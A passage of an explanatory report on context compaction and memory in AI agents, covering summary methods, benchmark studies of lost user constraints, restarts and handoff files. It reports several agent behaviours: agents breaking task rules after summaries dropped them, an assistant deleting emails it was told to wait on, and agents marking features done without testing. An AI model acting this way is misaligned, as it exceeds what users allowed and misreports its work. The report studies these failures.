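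2. A model reads the history and writes the summary. Anthropic's default instruction in the earlier edition asks for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", and developers can replace it with their own. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, asks for six things, among them the user's constraints and important technical decisions "and why they were made".
3. Software builds the new context. OpenCode combines the summary with the system prompt (the standing instructions that open every request) and an instruction to continue. Anthropic's API puts the summary in place of the messages it covers and can leave the last few turns word for word.
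4. The model reads the new context, most of which its KV cache does not cover, and takes its next step.

Turns kept word for word when the rest of the history is summarised may still lose their reasoning. Some models check whether a reasoning block comes back with its original history. On these models, Anthropic's on-demand summarisation can keep the reasoning in those turns if the developer meets certain conditions. With automatic summarisation, the developer must remove that reasoning or let the API drop it.

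*Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025) prints two summaries from a run in which Claude works through five customer support tickets. The limit was set at only 5,000 tokens for the demonstration. The first compaction call had 5,661 input tokens and 758 output tokens, and the next ordinary call had 2,087 input tokens. The second summary was written just after the agent fetched the last ticket, from a customer who was locked out of her account. It gives a plan for that ticket (its category, where to search, which team should get it) and notes that the agent had not decided whether being locked out justified a high priority. A summary can therefore record working understanding as well as facts. But the second summary omits one customer's tracking number and the refund times from the help articles, both of which were in the first.

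### Who can read the summary?

Anthropic returns the summary as ordinary text, which a user can read and a developer can paste into a message to any other model. OpenAI returns an encrypted item, which carries "key prior state and reasoning" into the next run and is "not intended to be human-interpretable". In the debugging session, the engineer could not read this item to check whether it still included the ban on `settings.yaml`.

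Encryption also keeps other companies' models from using the item, and OpenAI doesn't say in its guide whether a different OpenAI model can use it. The UK government's AI Security Institute supports both companies' built-in compaction in its testing software, Inspect, and describes the result as a "provider-specific representation". An operator who may want to change companies during a task is therefore safer with a plain-text summary.

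OpenAI's item could still pass on more of the predecessor's working understanding than a readable summary does, since it can include reasoning that the user has never seen, but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect it to check. The window OpenAI returns may also contain some of the original messages unchanged. Automatic compaction keeps tools that a developer added during the conversation, but a developer who requests compaction has to supply them again.

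### Five methods on three benchmarks

Salle and colleagues tested whether compaction harms an agent's work. They used OpenCode throughout and varied the method of compaction and the number of tokens at which it started, from 160,000 to 380,000. Their models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Gemini's history grew so slowly that it rarely compacted, so its results reveal little. The agents worked on tasks from three benchmarks:

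- In PaperBench, an agent writes the code to reproduce a machine-learning paper from scratch, and a language model grades the code against a rubric. The researchers used three of the 20 papers.
- In ProgramBench, an agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The score is the share of tests passed, and the main analysis covers two command-line tools.
- In PostTrainBench, an agent has ten hours and one chip to train a small model to do better on a given test. The researchers used two small models and three tests.

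At the 160,000-token threshold, Opus compacted about 5 times per run on average, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and Codex about 28 times. At 380,000 tokens, the averages were between 0.7 and 2, so the experiment compares frequent compaction with very little.

Opus and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every threshold. Codex is an older model with a window of 400,000 tokens, while the others have about a million. On PaperBench, Codex scored 0.38 at a threshold of 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above, where it matched the other models. Its ProgramBench scores hardly changed with the threshold. The PostTrainBench results varied too much to draw any conclusion.

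The researchers compared the five methods at the 160,000-token threshold. The table shows the results for PaperBench, where the differences were largest.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model summarises its own history | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Same, with old tool outputs removed as it works | Near baseline | Near baseline | Near baseline |
| Same, with the full history saved to a file | Near baseline | Near baseline | About 0.24 |
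| Same, with old reasoning deleted first | No drop | 0.43 | No drop |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary | No clear difference | 0.43 | 0.18 |

No method clearly beat the baseline on any of the benchmarks. GPT-5.4 did worse when its older reasoning was deleted, which may have happened because some conclusions appeared only there and so could not be included in the summary. The same deletion did not hurt the other two models, however.

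When the full history is saved to a file, the agent can recover anything the summary left out, because the summary includes the file's location. But the agent will only look if it suspects that something is missing. Reading long stretches of the file would also refill the context window, which may be why Codex did worse with the file.

Summaries by the cheaper Haiku worked well for Opus but not for the two OpenAI models. Salle and colleagues suggest this may be because Haiku and Opus come from the same company. Docker, whose software also runs agents, advises developers to use a smaller model for compaction, such as Haiku for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results for Opus fit that advice, but an operator who pairs models from different companies should test the combination first. The task also matters, and Salle and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on long documents in which summaries by the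 small GPT-5-nano worked about as well as those by GPT-5.

### How much six runs can show

Each task was run twice in each setting, so each PaperBench score averages six runs and each ProgramBench score averages four. The results for Opus and GPT-5.4 are evidence against a collapse like Codex's, but a drop of a few points could easily go undetected in samples this small.

The drop for Codex also depends on few runs, but it is more credible because the scores at the three highest thresholds agree with one another and Codex did badly at 160,000 tokens with several methods.

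The averages cover only runs that produced a valid submission. The researchers launched more runs until enough had succeeded, so the average didn't drop when an agent lost track of its work and submitted a program that didn't compile. Invalid submissions were common on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, though no method consistently had more of them. PaperBench had none that were the agents' fault, so leaving out failed runs is less likely to have inflated its scores.

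Salle and colleagues also grouped runs by how many times they had compacted. GPT-5.4 showed no decline, even after 16 or more compactions. Codex's scores began to fall at about eight compactions, and at 16 or more they were roughly 0.10 below the task average. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one between thresholds, because a run that is going badly may last longer and so compact more often. On PaperBench, the Codex runs with the most compactions spent most of their time repeating the same tests and rereading files.

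### Why the scores hold up

In all three benchmarks, the agent gets its goal at the start, no user changes it later, and the work accumulates in files. Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly". After a compaction, the agent can open the files to see how far it has got and recover much of what the summary left out. Summaries also often drop rules about how to do the work, but those rules may have little effect on the score.

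Codex's results support this explanation. On ProgramBench, where nearly everything the agent needs is in the files, Codex's score did not depend on the threshold. The explanation also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that deleting reasoning did no harm once the agent had written the code to disk.

The explanation doesn't account for the difference between Codex and GPT-5.4 on PaperBench, because both faced the same tasks. Newer models may write better summaries and work out more easily where they left off. Models with a context window of a million tokens may also have had more training in continuing after a compaction. Salle and colleagues can't tell these possibilities apart. If the first is right, the problem should shrink as models improve, at least for tasks of this kind.

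### When every entry matters

The account predicts that compaction will do badly when an answer depends on nearly everything in the history. Salle and colleagues cite two results from *Recursive Language Models* (2025) as an example. An agent that used GPT-5 and summarised as it went scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions with the documents supplied in advance, but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs.

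OOLONG-Pairs has 20 tasks based on long lists of entries. The model has to work out which category each entry belongs to, then return every pair of entries that meets some condition. A list of *n* entries contains

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

possible pairs, or 499,500 for a list of 1,000. If a summary preserves a share *s* of the entries, only about *s*² of the pairs remain. A summary that keeps 90% of the entries keeps 81% of the pairs, and one that keeps half keeps a quarter. For a question on BrowseComp-Plus, by contrast, a summary can drop almost everything the agent has read and still be good enough, provided it keeps the few relevant facts.

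The summaries may not have caused the score of 0.1, since a model can fail at such a task even with the whole list in its context. The agent was also summarising a text it had been given, whereas an agent in the middle of a task mostly summarises its own work. Real tasks can still have the same structure. In the debugging session, the engineer might ask which pairs of jobs ran at the same time on the nights the export failed. The agent could not answer from a summary that listed only the suspicious jobs, though it could go back to the logs.

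*Recursive Language Models* proposes an alternative to summarising. The long text stays outside the context window as a variable in a programming session, and the model writes code to inspect it, split it up and call itself on the pieces. The model can return to the original wording at any time. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports that the models could overthink and make redundant calls to themselves, which led to long delays and used a very large number of tokens.

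### Discarding the history altogether

Agents can also make room in the context window without a summary. They can delete old tool results and keep everything else, which Anthropic's *Context editing* describes as suited to work with heavy tool use where the agent no longer needs the old results. They can also delete everything except the original request and start the task again.

DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) compares summaries with a full restart on BrowseComp, a collection of difficult web questions. The model had a window of 128,000 tokens, and at least a fifth or so of the questions required more. It scored 51.4 with no method for freeing space. In the other tests, once a run had filled 80% of the window, the model either continued from a summary or restarted with all its earlier tool calls discarded. Summaries raised the score to as much as 60.2, with an average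 of 364 steps, and restarting raised it to 67.6.

Restarting could produce most of that gain simply by giving the model another attempt. Suppose each attempt gives the right answer with probability *p* and runs out of room with probability *o*. If the agent starts again whenever it runs out of room, its chance of success is

$$p + o\,p + o^2 p + \dots = \frac{p}{1 - o}.$$

With *p* = 0.514 and *o* = 0.20, the formula gives 64%. With *o* = 0.24, it gives 67.6%, the score that DeepSeek reported. The agreement is partly luck, because the formula assumes the same *p* and *o* for every attempt, whereas a hard question is likely to fill the window again. It also ignores any limit on the number of attempts. But it shows that a large gain is possible even if the new attempt inherits nothing from the old one. DeepSeek's other comparison supports this. Running several independent attempts at each question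 and keeping the one with the fewest steps gave a score similar to restarting, but took many more steps in total.

Discarding earlier work too often, however, makes a model repeat it. DeepSeek found that a model without its earlier reasoning works through the problem again at each tool call, and MiniMax argued the same about its own model. Starting over once after a long, unsuccessful search takes much less computation than starting over at every call.

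*QuarkMedSearch* (2026), on a search agent for medical questions, suggests that restarting can help because an agent that runs out of room has often chosen a poor search plan early on and kept following it. Restarting raised the medical search agent's score by 10.6 points on BrowseComp, to 57.6, and by 9.6 points on the Chinese version, to 67.1. The gains are smaller on harder searches. In *LoHoSearch* (2026), restarting combined with checking each answer against the question before submitting it raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 6.8 points, to 16.8, compared with 14 points on BrowseComp.

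A case from *AgentSwing* (2026) shows how a summary can keep a search on the wrong track. DeepSeek-V3.2 was trying to identify a rapper, and after 23 turns its history contained several wrong guesses and one promising new clue. The researchers continued the search in three ways from the same point:

- With a summary, the agent kept pursuing Lil Durk, its leading but mistaken guess.
- After a full restart, it went back to a broad search.
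- With only the most recent turns, it followed the new clue and soon found the answer.

This is a single case, which the researchers chose to illustrate their method. The method tries all three continuations for a few turns and then picks one. In another of their examples it picked the full restart, so no fixed rule would have been right both times.

The evidence from coding concerns a milder form of discarding. According to Salle and colleagues, *The Complexity Trap* (2025) compared summarising with replacing old tool outputs with a placeholder, and found that agents using placeholders solved as many SWE-bench Verified tasks at a lower cost. Those runs were much shorter than Salle and colleagues' own, and both methods left the original task visible to the agent. Removing old tool outputs also changed little in Salle and colleagues' PaperBench tests, but there the agents still wrote summaries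 when the context window filled up.

### What a successor inherits when discarding works

An agent that deletes only old tool outputs keeps its own messages and commands in their original wording, and its reasoning too if nothing else removes it. It can often recover the lost evidence by reopening a file. Its successor may therefore inherit its line of thought more exactly than from a summary. After a full restart, by contrast, the successor inherits only the request and whatever has changed outside the conversation.

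If a full restart does as well as a summary, a good score after compaction doesn't show that the summary helped the successor. Testing that requires a comparison in which the successor gets the task and the files but no account of earlier work. KC and Budathoki made this comparison in their study of interrupted repairs. The summary nearly halved the work for a fresh session of Qwen but had a much smaller effect on its success rate.

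Salle and colleagues did not test an agent without a summary, since all five of their methods include one. GPT-5.4 scored 0.59 on PaperBench after many compactions, but it might have scored nearly as well with only the files and the original task. Its score dropped to 0.43 with Haiku's summaries, which suggests that the content of a summary affects GPT-5.4's performance, although a poor summary could also be worse than none if it misdirects the agent.

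In the rapper search, the summary was the worst guide because it was the most faithful to what the predecessor had come to believe. In the debugging session, a summary that wrongly rules out the database would mislead its reader in the same way. An agent that starts again from the engineer's first message would probably recheck the database. It would also still have her ban on `settings.yaml` in her own words, whereas a summary in OpenCode replaces that message and may not repeat the ban. But the agent would lose everything the predecessor had worked out, including the plan for a one-worker run.

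Restarting is also safer in a web search than in most other work, because reading a page twice changes nothing. A support agent with no record of its earlier replies may answer the same customer twice. In Navid's example, the agent had just fetched the last ticket when the second compaction happened. Without a record of that ticket, it might have tried to fetch the next one, found the queue empty and finished, leaving the customer locked out of her account.

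## What does a summary leave out, and what does it add?

When a summary replaces the user's first message, a rule stated only in that message is lost unless the summary repeats it. Salle and colleagues counted how often summaries dropped such rules when agents rebuilt programs in ProgramBench. The first message tells the agent not to copy the original program, not to use the internet, and to write its own implementation instead of adapting or wrapping the original. Claude Sonnet 5 read every summary and recorded which of these three rules were missing.

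On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth, 2.41 from the fifteenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, even though OpenCode's prompt asks for the user's constraints. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries by hand and disagreed with Claude 21 times. In 16 of those cases, Claude had counted a rule as present that the researcher counted as missing, so the true losses are probably a little higher.

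### Why the loss slows down

The first summary loses 0.92/3, or about 31%, of the rules. If every later compaction lost the same share of the surviving rules, the number left after ten would be

$$3 \times \left(1 - \frac{0.92}{3}\right)^{10} \approx 0.08,$$

so about 2.9 rules would be gone. The observed loss of 1.93 is much smaller. After the first compaction, it corresponds to losing only about 7% of the surviving rules each time.

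One reason is that some rules are more likely to survive compaction than others. Suppose half of all rules have a 60% chance of disappearing at each compaction, and the other half never disappear. The first summary would then omit about 30% of the rules, close to the observed share, but about half of the original rules would remain after ten compactions.

The average also combines models that behave very differently. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, and 80% contained none of them. Those by GPT-5.4 omitted an average of 1.76. Those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51, and none omitted all three.

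This mixture makes the later figures hard to interpret. Opus compacts far less often than Codex, so the runs that reach a thirtieth compaction probably include few or no Opus runs. Part of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65 may come from this change in the mix of models rather than from summaries losing more rules. Even so, the first summaries by the two GPT models already lacked more than one rule on average. Once a rule is missing, the next summariser can't restore it unless the agent has written it down somewhere else.

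### Which instructions go missing

Three rules from one benchmark are limited evidence of what ordinary users lose, so Salle and colleagues took 44 real coding sessions, each with at least one compaction, from the public collection SWE-chat. A language model extracted 269 instructions that were still in force, and a judge checked whether the next summary kept them.

The summaries kept 81% of the instructions. They lost 6% of the feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 36% of the process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37% of the exclusions, which tell the agent what to leave alone. A second judge from another company put the overall loss at 24.5%, but also found that process instructions and exclusions were lost much more often than feature requirements.

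Salle and colleagues suggest that a summariser keeps what it needs to continue the task. It may be able to continue without a rule about how to work, even if it needs that rule to continue correctly. Feature requirements also leave traces in the code, while an untouched file looks the same whether or not anyone banned changes to it. In the debugging session, a summary would almost certainly mention the failing export, but the ban on changing `settings.yaml` is the kind of instruction that summaries lose most often.

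The sessions fit this explanation without proving it. Users may also mention features more often than rules, and repetition helps an instruction survive.

### Why one study finds 81% and another 17%

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that only 17% of side constraints survive compaction on average. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who deleted agents' reasoning.) Side constraints are user instructions that stay in force and govern how a model does its work, such as a ban on sending emails on the user's behalf. The team wrote 15 of them and inserted them, one at a time, into the first user message of long existing histories. A judge then checked whether the constraint was still there after compaction.

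The histories were about 100,000 tokens long, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows the percentage of constraints that survived. The general prompt is Anthropic's default. The structured prompt, which the open-source assistant OpenClaw uses, has a section for constraints and preferences.

| Method | Tool-using agent | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
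| Delete less important tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, general prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, general prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, structured prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, structured prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The 17% matches the plain average of all 24 figures, including the first two rows, where no model writes a summary. The open models average 9% and GPT-5.4-mini averages 50%, so the choice of summariser accounts for much of the gap. The SWE-chat summaries came from Claude Code, which ran on different models.

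The two sets also contain different kinds of instruction. More than a third of the SWE-chat instructions were feature requirements, which summaries rarely lose, but none of the 15 side constraints describes something to build. Among only the process instructions and exclusions in SWE-chat, about 64% survive, which is not far above GPT-5.4-mini's average.

The inserted constraints were also unrelated to the surrounding work. Each chat history joined about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser could reasonably have assumed that a rule from the first no longer applied. The SWE-chat judge accepted a rule if the summary clearly implied it, whereas Wang and colleagues told theirs to look for a stated instruction. No experiment has run the same summariser and judge on both collections, so nobody can say exactly how much each difference contributes.

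Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real bug reports, using the coding runs that resolved those reports. No method kept more than 28.6% of them, so artificial histories do not fully explain the losses. These tests used only the open models and the two methods without a summary.

Where a user states a rule also affects whether the summary keeps it. With the structured prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of the constraints placed in the first message of the agent histories, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those in the last message. In histories half as long, the figures were 59%, 70% and 81%. Shortening the history helped early constraints most, which suggests that a rule is more likely to survive when it is close to the request for a summary. Users often state their rules at the start, where the model kept the fewest. Labelling a constraint as important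 raised survival from 24% to 38%.

Explicitly asking the summariser to preserve every constraint raised the share that survived in the chat histories from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3, but most were still lost. Wang and colleagues preserved far more by using a separate small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message as it arrives and add any lasting constraint to a list, which the software appends to the summary. This list contained between 90% and 95% of the constraints in all three settings.

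### How long does a summary get?

Longer histories lose more partly because summaries grow much more slowly than the histories they cover. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters summarise histories of different lengths. The average summary of a 2,048-token history was 981 tokens long, or 48% of the original. When the history was 48 times as long, at 98,304 tokens, the average summary was only about three times as long, at 3,015 tokens, or 3% of the original.

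Cim and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't control this length because requests for more or less detail have little effect. Their figures for gpt-oss-120b fit poorly with that claim. On a 96,000-token history of question answering, its summary grew about fivefold, from 0.79% of the original with a "concise" prompt to 4.16% with a "very detailed" one, though even the longer version omits almost everything.

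The summaries also varied from one attempt to the next. Each model summarised the same history ten times. The standard deviation of the summary lengths was 20–34% of their mean at 4,000 tokens, depending on the model, and 43–172% at 96,000 tokens. The content also varied more at 96,000 tokens. On a similarity scale where 1 means that two texts have the same meaning, the average fell from 0.65–0.83 to 0.47–0.62.

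What a successor inherits therefore depends partly on chance. If the model in the debugging session summarised its work twice, one summary might mention the one-worker run and the other might not. A test of how faithfully successors continue the work should repeat both the summary and the continuation.

The proposed remedy divides the history into blocks and summarises them in parallel. Each call sees everything up to the end of its block but summarises only that block, and the software joins the results in order. With blocks of 4,000 tokens, the combined summary from gpt-oss-120b was 12% to 34% as long as the original, depending on the prompt. Smaller blocks produced summaries that preserved the answers to more questions about the history. Those summaries were also much longer, so the test doesn't show whether the blocks help apart from adding length. It also tested facts rather than rules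 or plans. A longer summary takes up some of the space that compaction was meant to free.

### Do agents break the rules they lose?

A missing rule does harm only if the agent would otherwise have followed it and has occasion to break it. In their main text, Salle and colleagues say that cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why it started. Their detailed counts support this only for Opus, which first broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 violating runs. For the two GPT models, this was true in only 1 of 21 runs. In 15 of the other 20, the violation followed a summary that had dropped the relevant rule.

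This doesn't show that the loss caused those violations, because the GPT models' summaries nearly always lacked most of the rules. For a better comparison, the researchers took runs with no violation before the first compaction and checked which rules the agent broke between each summary and the next compaction. The agent broke the rule in 23 of 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped it (0.6%) and in 3 of 1,040 where the summary had kept it (0.3%). Among SWE-chat instructions that became relevant again, agents violated 7 of the 24 that had been dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that had been preserved (19%). As expected, agents violated dropped rules more often in both comparisons, but either difference could easily be due to chance.

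Wang and colleagues found a clearer effect by creating situations in which the rule mattered. In one test, gpt-oss-120b had tools and received a request that could lead it to break one of six constraints. For example, a user who had forbidden it to send emails asked it to email a colleague. The table gives the share of responses that obeyed the constraint.

| What the model received | Obeyed |
|---|---|
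| Full history, no constraint | 27.8% |
| Full history with the constraint | 73.4% |
| Summary of that history | 31.8% |
| Summary, with the constraint added after it | 99.7% |

After compaction, the model behaved almost as if the user had never stated the rule. Even with the full transcript, which still contained the rule, it disobeyed about a quarter of the time. It followed the rule more often when the rule came at the end of a short summary than when it came at the beginning of 100,000 tokens.

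The same researchers tested a mailbox assistant. A user asked gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". The model deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it received a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the user's instruction to wait in 75 sessions, and the model deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 in which the summary kept the instruction. The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five wordings of the message, so they aren't 100 independent cases, but the difference is large.

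Restating the constraint after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the sessions without the reminder, the summary had also changed the request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails. Such a change could explain why a reminder doesn't always help, since the agent then has instructions both to delete and to wait.

A real incident prompted this experiment. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's AI alignment director, wrote that she had told her OpenClaw assistant to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete her inbox. Wang and colleagues cite her post and a Business Insider report, but they don't say that compaction caused the deletions, and their experiment shows only that it could have.

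### Plans that read like facts

In the mailbox session, the summary added a task that the user had never set. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, argue that compaction prompts encourage such additions. Of the 29 prompts they collected from agent software, 21 include a request for decisions or next steps. To list next steps, a summariser has to work out the state of the task and what should follow. Its conclusions then appear in the summary beside the results of tool calls, and the agent that reads the summary can't tell them apart.

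To measure this, they ran GPT-5.6 Luna with OpenClaw's structured prompt on 90 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark built on simulated apps. They call a summary entry supported if its content comes from a tool's output or from the previous summary. A model called Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, classified 26,881 entries from 667 summaries.

| Section of the summary | Unsupported entries |
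|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 86.1% |

An unsupported entry can still be correct. In a check against annotated entries, 90.6% of the unsupported ones were correct, compared with 92.2% of the supported ones. The user's request doesn't count as a source, so an entry that repeats it can be unsupported, which helps explain the 86.1%. Jev also tends to reject entries that do have a source.

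The additions also change from summary to summary. Each summary contained about four unsupported decisions and to-dos, but only 20.5% of these reappeared in the next summary. Some of this turnover may be rewording, because a thoroughly reworded entry counts as new. Supported decisions and to-dos disappeared at a similar rate, so a plan that the predecessor formed early may not reach a successor several compactions later.

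Min and Chen then had language models trace 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, that action carried out an entry in the summary. No tool output supported 22 of these entries, and tool output contradicted another three. The most common fault, in 15 runs, was a restatement that changed the meaning of the task. One user asked the agent to send a friend movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded the task as sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including those the friend hadn't asked for.

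These counts may exaggerate the damage. Agents also carry out many summary entries in successful runs, and the researchers did not count how often. Nine of the 35 failures also came from a single task scenario. The evidence that an entry caused a failure is stronger where the same task went differently without it. In one such task, a user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded this as a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line instead of changing its answer to "no". The agent failed in two of three runs, but succeeded in all three after the researchers removed the entry.

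### Removing what the summariser added

Min and Chen propose checking each entry in a new summary before the agent sees it. Software splits the summary into entries and searches the tool outputs for passages that might support them. Jev then estimates the probability that each entry contains information from those outputs or from the previous summary. The software deletes every entry that scores below 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged. It repeats the check at each compaction.

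They tested this on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, which has tasks with documents, spreadsheets and email. They ran each task three times, and the table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs.

| Benchmark and model | Summary as written | After pruning | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.3 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 55.4 | 62.5 | 73.8 |
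| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4 | 73.7 | 75.8 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 72.6 |

Pruning improved this measure in every setting, by between 2.1 and 8.9 percentage points. The smallest gain amounts to two tasks out of 95, and in that setting the average success rate over single runs fell by one point. The effect of pruning also depended on the judge. When the summarising model judged its own entries, pruning made the results worse in three of the four settings.

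The experiments triggered compaction often, at only 4,096 tokens on AppWorld and 2,048 on OfficeBench, and kept the user's original instruction in view throughout. Deleting an entry that restates the instruction is therefore fairly safe, because the agent can still read the user's own words. Even so, in one task pruning removed a note that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered this limit from the instruction, but MiniMax-M3 did not and failed in two of three runs. In OpenCode, where the summary replaces the first message, a deleted restatement might have been the only copy of a rule.

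Pruning can also raise the success rate while making the successor less faithful to its predecessor. Jev looks for each entry's source in tool outputs, so it finds none for a plan that the predecessor formed in its own reasoning. Pruning removed 35% to 72% of the open to-dos, depending on the setting. In the debugging session, it would probably delete the plan for a one-worker run but keep the wrong conclusion that the clean slow-query log rules out the database, because the log itself is real.

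## Can stored memories let a later session resume an earlier one?

A rule that a summary drops can still reach a later session if a copy exists outside the context window. Suppose the engineer stops work in the evening, with the export still failing, and opens a fresh session the next morning. The new session has no transcript and no summary, only what the software kept as memory. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, describe the usual procedure in two steps:

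$$M = \text{Extract}(D), \qquad y = G\big(q,\ \text{Retrieve}(q, M)\big).$$

Here *D* is the past conversations, *M* is the memories a program extracts from them (usually with a language model), *q* is the new request, and *y* is the answer the model *G* writes. Information can be lost if the extraction leaves it out or the retrieval does not return it.

### Profiles, facts and working files

A profile is a list of statements about the user, such as her job or the style of answer she prefers. ChatGPT may extract these statements after each turn and Claude at the end of a session, according to *PersistBench* (2026). Many products then load the whole list into every new conversation, whether or not it is relevant. Of the major agents *MemoSync* (2026) examined, only Kimi published a limit on the list, 50 entries. A profile might record that the engineer runs the billing system and likes short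 replies, but it would rarely include the state of one bug.

Other systems store separate facts and search them when a request arrives, so they can keep many thousands. A model writes the facts during or after a conversation, or a script converts them from existing data. The successor receives only the facts that match the search, and it may not have enough information to search for the right ones.

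Working files are notes that an agent writes, usually in the project folder, for its next session to read at the start. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, reports that Gemini CLI adds notes to a file called `GEMINI.md` and that Cline creates files of rules. Five of the agents in the study, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, keep nothing and treat each task as independent. A working file can describe the task in as much detail as the agent chooses, but it omits anything the agent had not written down when the session ended.

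### Fresh sessions on a long project

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a set of working files for software projects that last hours or days. (A harness is the software that runs an agent.) It compares the sessions to engineers on shifts who arrive with no memory of the previous shift. The work proceeds in four steps:

1. The first session, which has its own prompt, prepares the project. It turns a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a list of features, each with a flag for whether it passes its tests. It also creates a progress file, a script that starts the application and a Git repository, which stores every saved version of the code.
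2. Each later session starts with an empty context window and reads the progress file and the Git history to find out how far the work has got.
3. It runs the script, so that it begins with a working application.
4. It works on one feature, tests it, saves the code in a clean state and updates the progress file for the next session.

Most of these parts address a failure that Anthropic had seen, as *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* and ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) describe.

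| What went wrong | What Anthropic added |
|---|---|
| The agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with the code broken and undocumented | One feature at a time, with a clean save at the end |
| A later session saw the existing progress and declared the project finished | The feature list with its pass flags |
| The agent marked features as done without trying them from end to end | Tests in a real browser |
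| Sessions repeated work that was already done | The progress file and the Git history |

AI Engineer (2026) reports that Anthropic chose JSON, a strict data format, for the feature list because its models were less likely to overwrite a file in that format.

In a 2026 post, Anthropic explains why it had preferred fresh sessions to compaction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as its context window filled, which the company calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this, because the same agent continued with a shortened history. Clearing the window and starting a new agent from a handoff file fixed it, provided the file contained the state of the work and the next steps. The problem largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic went back to one continuous session with automatic compaction. With Opus 4.6, it also stopped dividing the work into one-feature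 stages.

It kept two other agents: a planner that expands a short request into a specification, and an evaluator that tries out the finished application. The agents communicate through files. In the version with stages, the evaluator and the agent that wrote the code first agreed in writing on what would count as done. A later session can use such an agreement to judge the work without relying on the earlier session's opinion of it. Progress notes often lack such a standard.

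These posts report engineers' experience rather than controlled tests. Anthropic compared its full arrangement with a single agent on one task, building a program for making video games. The full arrangement cost more than 20 times as much and produced a working game, which the single agent did not. But the two differed in too many ways to credit the result to the files.

### Stored facts against repeated summaries

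A controlled comparison comes from Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*. They store each fact as a record with four parts: subject, predicate, object and provenance (where the fact came from). If a user mentions that the team decided against Redis, a program for caching data, a model can write the record

$$(\text{caching technology},\ \text{vetoed},\ \text{Redis}),\quad \text{provenance: team meeting, 2025-01-15}.$$

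Software computes each record's address from its subject and predicate. To answer a question, a small model identifies the question's subject and predicate, the software fetches the record at the corresponding address, and a larger model writes the answer.

In the first test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 compressed 2,000 invented facts about drugs (111,000 characters) into a summary of about 3,000 characters, then answered 20 questions. Using the summary, it answered 40% correctly and replied to the other 60% that it did not have the information. It answered all 20 correctly when it had the stored records.

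The true retention rate for all 2,000 facts is probably much lower than 40%. At an average of 55 characters per fact, a summary of that length can hold only about 54 facts, or less than 3% of the total. In Zahn and Chana's own follow-up, the same model scored 25% when the text was compressed to half its length and 0% at a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth. The 40% figure also comes from just 20 questions and a single random seed.

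The second test is closer to a handoff. Zahn and Chana placed 20 project constraints in an 88-turn conversation, mentioning each once in passing. One constraint was a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. They summarised the conversation, then twice added more work and summarised again.

| Record | Constraints correct |
|---|---|
| Full conversation | 100% |
| After one summary | 91% |
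| After two | 62% |
| After three | 46% |
| Stored records | 100% |

These figures are averages over five seeds. The first summary lost no constraint completely, but it made 9% of them less precise. The second summary lost about a third of the remaining constraints, and the next lost about a quarter of those still left. When a constraint disappeared, the model usually made the ordinary choice without showing doubt. A reader who didn't know about the seven retries would see nothing odd about three retries.

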